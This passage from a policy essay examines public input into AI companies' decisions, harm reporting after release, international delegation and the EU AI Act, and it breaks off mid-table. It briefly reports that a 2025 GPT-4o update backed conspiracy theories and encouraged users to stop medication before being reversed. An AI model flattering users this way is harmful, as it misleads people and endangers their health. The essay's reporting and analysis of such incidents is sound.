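- **Data:** what information developers collect, and which of it they use for training.
- **Labelling:** who labels the training examples, and what happens when they disagree.
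- **Design:** how to balance properties such as explainability and environmental impact.
- **Objectives:** what the system should optimise, including trade-offs between accuracy, safety, fairness and cost.

People could also influence how a finished system behaves, and the companies' exercises have mostly been about this. The exercises have not covered whether to authorise a system, the decision that would give the public the most control over deployment.

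Bachmann and colleagues treat each of these decisions as a problem in social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. Theorists write down properties that a fair voting rule should have, called axioms, and then check which rules satisfy them. In the Polis example, this method reveals a conflict between two reasonable axioms: a statement with more total support should rank higher, and a large group should not be able to override a small one. X should rank higher under the first and Y under the second, so no rule can satisfy both.

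Whoever picks the voting rule can therefore affect the outcome before anyone votes, and in Anthropic's experiment the researchers picked it. Bachmann and colleagues think the public should also decide questions like how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Otherwise, they warn, developers could use technical arguments to override what people want. Their theory can help compare voting rules, but it doesn't oblige companies to hold a vote.

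### Reporting harm after release

Most of these exercises ask people to imagine how a model should behave. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that people report what happened when they used one. People affected by a system would report specific problems, an administrator would combine the reports to find patterns, and certain patterns would lead to action.

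Their model is the US reporting system for vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves very little, since some people would have developed it anyway. But if there are more reports than the normal rate would predict, officials investigate. A similar system for AI could pick up a problem that a company never thought to test for.

None of the company consultations got a version of a model withdrawn, but ChatGPT users helped do so without a formal system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and people complained online that it supported conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later.

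Dai and colleagues point out that complaints on social media work best when a problem is widespread and makes for an entertaining post. A medical transcription tool that makes mistakes with drugs taken on a schedule could be more dangerous but would be unlikely to go viral. A hospital that collected reports from its staff could find the pattern and warn its doctors and the developer.

The administrator could be the system's developer, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a government agency. The developer can act fastest because it can restore the previous version itself, but it has a reason to play down the reports. An agency would be more independent but would need legal power to order a withdrawal. No reporting system would be much use against a sudden catastrophe.

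### Is it "market research"?

Garrison Lovely describes company consultations as little more than "market research", which fits much of this record. OpenAI chose the prompts in its 2025 study and decided internally which changes to accept. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, so OpenAI has to weigh the public's wishes against its own interests. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly criticises several projects for collecting people's views without giving those people any power over the final model.

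Companies usually keep their market research private, but Anthropic published the public constitution, its data and code, and a long list of its own judgement calls, including some it thought might have been mistakes. OpenAI turned down a feature that many participants wanted, which would be unusual if the exercise were market research.

OpenAI says it keeps the final say partly because participants ranked responses to specific prompts without necessarily considering the wider effects on society. A political message written for a particular voter may look harmless, but OpenAI has to consider what would happen if someone sent millions of them. That risk is a good reason to refuse the request, but participants may have overlooked it partly because of how OpenAI designed the study. OpenAI could have explained the risk and asked them again.

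The companies can also reasonably say that 1,000 people have no mandate to decide for everyone else. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes choosing the people who rate AI responses by lottery, but warns that even a group with the right demographics is not fully legitimate. Company executives have no public mandate either, however, and Amodei's complaint that legislatures are too slow to help with Claude's constitution is not a reason to ignore an online vote.

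These arguments support letting a company refuse particular requests, but not letting it control the whole process. The company could let an independent body set the questions, promise to answer every recommendation publicly, and state in advance its possible grounds for refusal. Frazier's proposed council would add financial pressure by tying federal contracts to the constitutions it chose.

Meta has accepted binding decisions from outsiders on content moderation. The Oversight Board, which it launched in 2019, can overrule it on whether particular posts stay up. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (July 2026), board members Yoshino and Lemos argued that AI companies need a similar body that makes binding decisions, controls its own membership, has money the company can't take back, and applies standards the company can't change for its own convenience. Both writers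 have an interest in promoting their own institution, and the public doesn't elect its members. Still, the board shows that a company can give up the final say on some decisions and stay in business.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to fund their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting, according to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026). The companies compare it to the American financial industry's self-regulator. Austin replies that a government agency oversees that regulator, while nobody would oversee the new authority.

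None of this answers Lovely's deeper objection, that companies never ask whether they should build the technology. Austin quotes Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. Austin thinks most people would refuse that trade, and also cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans supported pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. A company that asked its own participants about a pause would probably get the same answer, and would then have to reject it publicly or stop while its competitors carried on.

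## How decisions pass from voters to international bodies

A company that pauses AI development on its own may fall behind its competitors, and a country that makes its companies pause runs the same risk. Governments can deal with this by agreeing on common rules, and they often set up an international body to monitor the rules, settle disputes about them or change them.

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, describe delegation to an international body as a further link in the chain from voters through legislatures to governments. The international body may then pass work on to its own staff, another organisation or a private contractor.

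Their definition of delegation includes bodies that only give advice. It leaves out summits such as those of the G7, a group of rich democracies, because the leaders have not given the group any authority in advance.

How common delegation is depends on what counts as delegation. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) found that almost half of international agreements delegate some power. *The Myth of International Delegation* (Guzman and Landsidle, 2008) argues that states very rarely delegate sovereignty in any meaningful way. Both can be right, because states in Koremenos's data most often delegate the power to settle disputes, and a state can let a tribunal interpret a rule without letting anyone else write new ones.

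### Five forms of cooperation

The table starts with the form that takes least from a national parliament.

| Form | Who decides | Can it bind a state that objects? | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Experts advise, and each state decides | No | Ignores the advice |
| Voluntary coordination | Governments, by agreement | No | Stops taking part |
| Treaty with fixed duties | Governments negotiate, and each state ratifies | No, but later governments inherit the duties | Withdraws on the treaty's terms |
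| Treaty body that can change the rules | Member states, sometimes by majority vote | Sometimes | Rejects the change if the treaty allows it, or withdraws |
| Body that makes law by majority vote | Member governments, sometimes with an elected parliament | Yes | Leaves the whole organisation |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research and sets out options, which governments are free to reject. But such advice can gain force if a later treaty refers to it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission publishes voluntary food standards, but under World Trade Organization rules, a country that wants stricter ones must produce scientific evidence for them. The EU lost a case over hormone-treated beef on this point. Voluntary safety tests for AI could become hard to avoid in the same way if a trade agreement adopted them.

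Voluntary coordination, such as a promise by G7 leaders, takes no legal power from parliaments. A parliament can refuse to pass the laws its leader promised, but the leader may then face embarrassment abroad, which puts some pressure on the parliament to pass them.

A treaty can set fixed duties, such as requiring two countries to extradite each other's suspects. Legislators can read every duty before the state accepts it. The next government inherits those duties, even if it campaigned against them. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, notes that they survive even a change from dictatorship to democracy.

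A state may also consent because refusing would leave it worse off. Hathaway cites the political scientist Lloyd Gruber, who argues that Mexico joined the North American trade agreement for this reason. In Gruber's account, Mexico would have preferred no agreement at all, but it feared losing American customers because of an earlier agreement between the United States and Canada. A country that depends on American chips could face a similar choice over an AI treaty.

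Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, member countries can tighten the limits on harmful chemicals by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits also bind countries that voted against them. An AI treaty might need a similar power to lower a computing threshold as training methods improve, because waiting for every parliament to ratify each change could take years. But a parliament that ratified the original threshold would also be accepting later ones it had not seen.

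Some international bodies can make law by majority vote, and the European Union is the main example. The UN Security Council can also issue binding decisions on peace and security, with nine votes out of 15. Most UN members have no seat on the Council, so it can bind them without giving them a vote. Each of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto these decisions.

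One organisation can use several of these forms, and the same rule can restrict one country much more than another. Bradley and Kelley compare Iran with the Dominican Republic, which both accept international limits on nuclear weapons. The limits barely constrain the Dominican Republic because it has neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. Likewise, a cap on frontier AI would restrict the United States and China far more than a country with no frontier developer, yet each country might have one vote on the level of the cap.

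### When silence counts as consent

The World Health Organization (WHO) combines several of these forms. Its emergency recommendations are only advice. Its Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, is a treaty that each state must ratify. Its International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries detect and report outbreaks, and members can amend them without approval from every parliament.

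An amendment to the Regulations takes effect as follows:

1. A state or the WHO's director-general proposes it.
2. The World Health Assembly, where every member state has a seat, adopts it.
3. The director-general formally notifies all states, which starts a ten-month period for objections.
4. A state can reject the amendment or enter a reservation, which excludes or modifies part of it. An objection that arrives late has no effect.
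5. Two months after the deadline, the amendment binds every state that did not reject it.

The Assembly adopted a large set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and committed countries to work towards fairer access to medical products. Most states had until 19 July 2025 to object. The few that had rejected an earlier change shortening the objection period had until 19 March 2026 (WHO, 2024).

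The United States started the process of revising the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations in 2022 by proposing its own amendments. President Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, welcomed the result as progress. On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline for objections, President Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, rejected all the amendments. They complained of "unelected global actors" and said the amendments would have bound the country even though it was leaving the WHO.

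In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US Department of Health and Human Services falsely claimed that the amended Regulations would let the WHO order global lockdowns. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the WHO cannot decide on lockdowns, according to Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025). The British government, which accepted the amendments, also told its parliament that WHO recommendations do not bind countries.

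Kennedy and Rubio's joint statement complained, more defensibly, that the amendments would give the WHO undue influence over American health policy. Non-binding advice can influence governments, and Bradley and Kelley say this "soft delegation" deserves more study. But governments can also resist it. In the Otago Daily Times' *Baffling back-out*, vaccine researcher Helen Petousis-Harris points out that New Zealand chose stricter Covid-19 measures than the WHO advised. New Zealand nevertheless rejected the amendments in March 2026. Its foreign minister, Winston Peters, said Wellington, not Geneva, should make decisions about New Zealanders' health.

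The procedure raises a better objection than the lockdown claim. Under the Health Regulations, a state that does nothing accepts a new rule, whereas under ordinary ratification it would not be bound. The deadline for rejecting a rule can be too short for a parliament, even if it gives a health ministry enough time. Seven countries rejected the 2024 amendments because they needed more time to put them through their domestic procedures.

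A legislature may have little part in the decision, as Britain's acceptance of amendments to the International Health Regulations shows. Officials concluded that the country already met all but three of the new requirements: naming a national authority, including the new alert level in its plans and sending representatives to a committee. Ministers announced their acceptance five days before the deadline, in a written statement that mentioned no vote (UK Parliament, *International Health Regulations amendments*, 2025). These duties are minor, but ministers could accept much larger ones by the same procedure.

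Ratification gives parliaments more control but can take far longer. South Centre (2025) contrasts the Regulations with the Pandemic Agreement, which cannot take effect until states ratify it. In November 2026 governments again failed to finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria. States cannot sign the agreement until the annex is ready, and negotiators now have until May 2027, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026).

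### How the EU can outvote a government

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which in most fields is the only body that can propose them. They then need approval from both the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote, and the European Parliament, which voters elect directly.

In the Council, a proposal from the Commission usually needs votes from at least 55 per cent of member states, currently 15 of 27. Those states must also together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

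An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because a law needs the support of a fixed share of all member states. Any 13 states can therefore block a law, since only 14 would be left to support it. The 13 smallest could do this with about 10 per cent of the EU's population.

Under the EU's treaties, it takes at least four states to block a law on population grounds, so even large countries need allies. Germany, France and Italy could lose a vote together, even though they have about 47 per cent of the population and the other 24 states fall well short of the 65 per cent threshold. Some subjects, including tax and most foreign policy, need unanimity, so one government can stop a decision.

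In September 2015 EU governments used a majority vote to order the relocation of 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against, but the decision applied to them too. Hungary and Slovakia challenged it in the EU's Court of Justice and lost. Poland had voted in favour, but its government lost an election in October 2015 and the new government refused to take part.

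In 2020 the Court ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken EU law. By then the scheme had expired, and Hungary had not taken in anyone under it. The majority was unable to make these governments comply in time, even though it could legally bind them.

EU law usually has more force than this because national courts apply it. In the 1960s, the Court of Justice established that EU law overrides conflicting national law and that people can rely on it in national courts. Hathaway cites the political scientists Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell, who argue that the founding treaty contained neither principle and that member governments opposed both. Other scholars dispute this and give governments more credit for European integration. If Stone Sweet and Brunell are right, states can lose more control than they agreed to give up, even without a vote.

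### What it takes to undo a decision

Suppose a country requires companies to get a licence before they release a frontier model, and a new majority wins an election on a promise to scrap the requirement. What it has to do depends on where the rule came from:

| | National statute | Treaty | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The government or legislators | Usually the government | The European Commission |
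| Who must agree | The national legislature, and in some countries the president | Other members to change the treaty, but usually not to leave it | 15 of 27 governments with 65% of the population, and the European Parliament |
| Waiting period | Whatever the repeal law sets | Often a notice period, such as six months for the WTO | None fixed, but EU laws often take more than a year |
| If other countries refuse | Their consent is not needed | The country can leave if the treaty allows it | The country can leave the EU, normally after two years' notice |
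| What else the country gives up by leaving | Nothing | The treaty's other benefits | All the benefits of EU membership |

A new majority can repeal a statute most easily in a parliamentary system, where it usually controls both the government and the main chamber. In the United States, a new majority may also need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a statute can be harder to undo than a treaty with a simple exit clause.

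Hathaway explains that some treaties let a state leave at any time, while others make it wait a fixed number of years or allow withdrawal only at set intervals. The UN Charter has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention, which sets out general rules for treaties, a state usually can't leave a treaty that doesn't provide for withdrawal.

Leaving is easiest when an agreement stands alone. In the 1960s the United States joined an agreement that gave the International Court of Justice authority over disputes about consular relations. From the late 1990s the Court used this authority to rule on the cases of foreigners who faced the death penalty in America after police had failed to tell them of their right to contact their consulate. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2005 but remained in the UN. A country that dislikes one EU law cannot withdraw from that law alone and remain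 in the EU.

After the 2016 referendum, Britain gave formal notice in March 2017 and left the EU in January 2020. At first it kept most EU rules as national law, which Parliament could then repeal like other statutes. A country that wanted to scrap only one rule on AI would be very unlikely to think leaving the EU worthwhile.

A legislature can also stop applying a treaty at home. If Congress passes a statute that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts follow the statute. The United States would still be breaking the treaty, and the other countries bound by it could retaliate.

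Some of this difficulty is deliberate. Hathaway argues that agreements would be nearly useless if governments could not bind their successors. If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, each would want to know that the other couldn't resume training the day after a change of leader. A long notice period would give them that assurance, but it would also make American voters wait longer to reverse a bad agreement.

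### Why negotiating abroad strengthens governments at home

Bradley and Kelley point out that in most international institutions only the executive represents a state. Ministers and diplomats decide what to propose, what to concede and when to settle, and legislators usually see the result afterwards. Because legislators took no part in the negotiations, they may not know whether the government could have got a better deal.

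The government can then present parliament with a treaty to accept or reject as a whole. Legislators can amend an ordinary bill line by line, but if they change a treaty, every other party has to agree to the changes. Some treaties let a state opt out of particular provisions, but others forbid it.

Suppose AI rules are scored from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict). The country has no rules, parliament wants a 4, and the government wants an 8. If the government introduces a bill, parliament can amend it to 4. If the government brings home a treaty set at 7, parliament can only accept or reject it. Parliament accepts the treaty because 7 is three points from what it wants, while having no rules is four points away.

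Parliament could reject the treaty and pass its own law at 4, but that law would not bind other countries. The government's power also has limits, because other governments must agree to the 7. A government that wants weaker rules than its parliament does could use the same tactic by negotiating a treaty that caps how strict national rules may be.

Research on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives this argument some support. Hathaway cites work by the political scientist James Vreeland, who found that governments became more likely to seek IMF agreements as more domestic actors gained the power to block legislation. He argues that governments use the IMF's conditions to push through policies they could not pass alone. But a loan gives the IMF unusual leverage, and a government negotiating an AI treaty might have no comparable way to pressure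 its legislators.

The effect also depends on how a country approves agreements. American treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a policy may be harder to pass as a treaty than as a statute. However, the House of Representatives has no vote on treaties, and presidents make some agreements without asking either chamber. Hathaway proposes putting more international agreements to a majority vote in both chambers, as with ordinary laws.

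A vote on the original agreement does not give legislators control over later changes. The executive decided on the health amendments both in Britain, which accepted them, and in the United States, which rejected them. Kennedy and Rubio acted in the name of American self-government, but without a vote in Congress.

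## What governments have already handed over on AI

The European Union's AI Act is the only case so far in which elected representatives have given a supranational body power over frontier models. Under the Act, the European Commission can have a model withdrawn from sale in all 27 member states, even if one of them objects. Other arrangements reduce voters' control much less. They include a human rights treaty that is not yet in force, a UN panel that gives advice, trade rules that limit what regulators can demand, and US–China understandings that are partly unwritten.

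### How the AI Act passed

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Ministers from all 27 governments approved it on 21 May, as Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) reported. Under the EU's majority rule, the Act could have bound a government that voted against it, but no government did.

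Governments disagreed over parts of the Act before the unanimous vote. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the models behind chatbots and proposed codes of conduct instead, but the final Act contained binding rules. The three governments would have needed at least one more country to block it, and a government that expects to lose a vote may prefer to bargain for changes and then vote yes. So the majority rule may have influenced the result even though nobody was outvoted.

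### The Commission's powers over models

The Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The Commission delegates this work to its own AI Office. It can:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
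- evaluate a model, and ask for access to its source code to do so;
- require a developer to reduce a serious risk;
- have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled;
- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with €40 billion in revenue could owe up to €1.2 billion if it refused a request to withdraw a model.

Many cases may end in a settlement. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* sets out a "structured dialogue" in which a developer can offer to reduce a risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and close the case. Officials and a company could therefore agree on the conditions for selling a model to about 450 million people without a vote in any parliament.

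National parliaments also lost the power to set stricter rules on AI, except where the AI Act specifically allows them. If Danish voters elected a parliament that had promised to license every frontier model, Denmark would have to persuade the Commission to propose amending the Act and then find a majority for the amendment. Nor could a country keep a model on sale if the Commission ordered its withdrawal.

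Member states kept some important powers. The AI Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and national authorities still supervise most other AI systems. They can also use other laws, including data protection law, which the Act leaves in place. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

The European Parliament, which voters elect, approves the commissioners and can dismiss all of them together by a two-thirds vote. Companies can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. But voters in one country cannot remove the Commission by themselves, whereas Americans can at least replace the president who appoints their commerce secretary.

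The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use its powers.

### Changing the threshold without a new law

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

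The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers in an existing law. It consults national experts, adopts the new threshold and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, either body can block the change within three months or extend that period by another three.

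This procedure requires opponents, rather than supporters, to find a majority. The original AI Act needed the support of at least 15 governments to pass, whereas blocking a new threshold would take at least 15 governments in the Council or a majority of all members of the Parliament, currently 361 of 720. An abstention therefore counts in favour of a delegated act, although it would count against an ordinary EU law.

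If 13 governments opposed lowering the threshold, they could block the change in an ordinary law but not in a delegated act. A delegated act would therefore bind developers in their countries to the lower threshold, including smaller developers that the original one left out.

The Parliament or the Council can also take this power away from the Commission at any time, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Doing so requires the same large majorities and does not cancel changes already in force.

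A good reason to delegate this decision is that the AI Act took three years to pass, so a threshold that only a new law could change would soon be out of date. The Commission can also lower its threshold, which the American official in charge of the FRONTIER Act's thresholds could not do.

### The private bodies that write the standards

The AI Act also sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety parts in medical devices. These requirements cover accuracy, human oversight and other properties. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards that explain how to meet them. Their members are national standards institutes, and many of the experts who draft the standards work for companies.

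Companies can comply in other ways, but following an approved standard gives them a legal presumption that they meet the requirements it covers, which makes the standards very influential. The Commission has some control because it decides whether to give a standard this status and can write its own specifications if the associations do not produce adequate ones.

The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk requirements. The unelected private associations writing the standards had therefore helped delay rules that elected representatives had passed. Industry and several governments also contributed by pressing for lighter rules.

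Frontier developers mostly rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025 with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU AI Act still applies to its models.

### What national parliaments can do

The Commission must send proposed EU laws to national parliaments, which have eight weeks to object that the EU should leave the matter to its member states. Each parliament has two votes, split between its chambers if it has two. If objections reach a third of the votes (18 of 54), the Commission must usually review the proposal, but it can keep the text unchanged if it gives reasons.

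Parliaments reached that threshold only three times in the procedure's first 15 years, and never over the AI Act. They can use the procedure to object to the EU acting at all, but not to how strict a rule is. The procedure also does not cover delegated acts or orders to withdraw a model.

A parliament usually has more influence through its own government's vote in the Council. Danish ministers, for example, need the backing of a parliamentary committee before they negotiate on important EU laws. That gives Danish legislators control over Denmark's position, but the other governments can still outvote Denmark.

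### The amendments of 2026

The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and they became law in July 2026. The new Parliament elected in June 2024 approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). About 65 per cent of participating members voted in favour, compared with 85 per cent for the original Act. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that the governments adopted the amendments on 29 June at a meeting of employment, health and consumer affairs ministers. The EU often gives final approval this way once governments have settled a text, but the practice makes it harder for voters to see who was responsible.

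The main changes were:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | Rules due in August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Rules due in August 2027 | August 2028 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Banned if a system is meant for this, or if it foreseeably and repeatably does it without adequate safeguards |
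| Systems built on a general-purpose model | AI Office supervised them if one company made both | Also covers companies in the same corporate group, with some exceptions |
| AI in very large platforms and search engines | Mainly national authorities | AI Office |
| Codes of practice | Commission could give them general legal validity | Commission lost this power |

The ban on AI that makes sexual images is a direct decision about deployment, because it stops companies from selling a system that lacks adequate safeguards but not from developing the technical ability to make such images.

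The amendments also moved more supervision from national authorities to the EU, although the Parliament presented them as simplification. A national authority that wants action against a system under the AI Office's control must now ask the AI Office, which has four months to say whether it will act. Removing the power over codes of practice was a much smaller change in the other direction, because the codes have little legal force.

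Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mostly gave itself more time. She thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and postponing a requirement does not make it less demanding. Her criticism is reasonable for the high-risk rules but does not apply to the transfer of supervision to the AI Office.

The amendments are also evidence of how easily EU law can be reversed. The EU changed a major law in less than eight months, faster than Congress has moved any frontier AI bill. But it could do so because the Commission wanted the change and most governments agreed.

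### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires countries that join to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it. Once five signatories have ratified, including at least three Council of Europe members, three months must pass before the convention takes effect on the first day of the next month. The EU is not a member, so four more signatories still had to ratify, at least three of them member states. Even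 if all four did so in mid-December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) notes that signatories are legally bound to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh describes the convention as "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments can therefore gain a reputation for supporting human rights before they have to change their laws.

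Jimoh's account fits the record, but ratification could also be slow for ordinary reasons, such as votes in parliament and checks on existing law. Two years is not unusually long for ratifying a treaty.

Once in force, the convention would create a Conference of the Parties, where member countries would discuss how to interpret the convention and monitor how they carry it out. Portfolio points out that the conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. It could still shape what countries expect of each other, which gives cautious governments another reason to wait.

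The convention also requires governments to address the risks from private companies' AI, but lets them choose between applying its principles to the companies and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU said it would apply the principles through the AI Act, so joining added little to what companies in Europe already had to do.

In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) concludes that exempting most private-sector activity will probably limit the convention's effectiveness. "Exempting" is slightly too strong, because governments must still do something about companies. But a government could comply with the convention without controlling when companies release frontier models.

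The convention's content is modest, but the EU's ratification of it bypassed national parliaments. The EU joined on behalf of all its member states, so none of them appears among the signatories. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its members, so the 27 parliaments did not each hold a ratification vote. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

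### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The UN secretary-general nominates them and the General Assembly appoints them. They assess research on AI's risks, benefits and effects and write an annual report, but under the resolution that created the panel, their work must not prescribe policy.

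The General Assembly appointed the panel's first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Congress lost no power as a result, because the panel cannot order a government or a company to do anything.

Governments met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue, with companies, researchers and campaigners also taking part. The Dialogue lets them exchange views and compare policies, but it cannot adopt binding rules. Its second meeting is due in New York in 2027.

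No treaty yet requires countries to restrict AI capabilities that the panel judges dangerous. If a future treaty did, the panel's advice could gain legal force, as the Codex food standards have.

### Trade rules on source code

Some trade agreements stop legislatures from demanding a company's source code. Under the agreement that took effect between them in 2020, the United States, Mexico and Canada may not require a company from another of the three to hand over its source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling or using its software. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower clause that covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure.

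Companies wanted these clauses because some governments, including China's, had made foreign firms share technology in return for access to their markets. A stolen copy of the code could also help a competitor or a hacker. But a safety inspector may want to see the same code.

The North American clause protects a company only from the governments of the other two countries. Congress could make OpenAI hand its code to an American regulator, but Canada's parliament could not make handing over the code a general condition for offering ChatGPT in Canada. Since most frontier developers are American, the clause restricts Canada and Mexico much more than the United States.

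But it has large exceptions. A regulator can demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if it protects the code from disclosure. A government can also invoke its essential security interests. Canada could therefore inspect a chatbot's code after a serious incident, but would probably break the agreement if it required every foreign developer to submit code before release.

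The clause may not cover a model's weights, because they are produced by training rather than written as code. Negotiators finished the agreement before ChatGPT existed, and its text does not mention weights. Many safety tests also need access only to the model, not its code. The clause is therefore a minor obstacle to testing a model before release, but it could be a larger one to checking how a company trained it.

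If Canada ignored the clause, the United States could bring the dispute before a panel and eventually raise tariffs. The panel could not strike down the Canadian law. Canada could also leave the agreement with six months' notice, but it would lose the agreement's other benefits.

American legislators had a limited role in accepting this rule. The House approved the agreement by 385 votes to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10, but under the procedure for trade deals neither chamber could amend it. A US digital trade agreement with Japan contains a similar clause, and the president brought that agreement into force without a vote in Congress.

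In October 2023, the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew American support for a source-code clause and for rules protecting cross-border data flows in electronic commerce talks at the World Trade Organization. Her office said it wanted to leave Congress room to decide how to regulate technology companies. Some members of Congress praised the decision, while others complained that it helped China and that she had not properly consulted them. The text that negotiators published in July 2024 contained no source-code clause.

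Tai's decision preserved legislators' freedom to regulate, but Congress did not make that decision. A later trade representative could support the clause again, and her decision did not change the agreements already in force.

### Understandings between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have the most power to slow frontier AI, and so far they have handed none of it to a joint body. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced these plans, but that Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A channel can help two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't let either stop the other's models.

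The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.

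Bessent's descriptions differ in scope. In the interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. According to the even vaguer Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That account doesn't mention military decisions.

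Neither the US nor China has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a person or a machine made a decision.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had made this statement, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The White House included the agreement in its published account of the meeting.

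These understandings do not reduce American sovereignty, since a president can abandon them at any time. But they give legislators almost no role. Congress did not vote on them and cannot examine their terms, because nobody wrote them down. China has no freely elected legislature to review them.

### Comparing the arrangements

Some elected representatives want to go further. In November 2026 the European Parliament called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is not binding, but it is evidence that legislators may be willing to delegate more authority over AI, as those who raise the sovereignty objection predict.

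So far, governments have given up significant control over AI only within the EU, which already had a parliament, courts and decades of shared law. Other arrangements either leave the decision with each government or restrict only a small part of what a legislature might do.

| Arrangement | Binding force | Voting rule | Exit | Part played by elected legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
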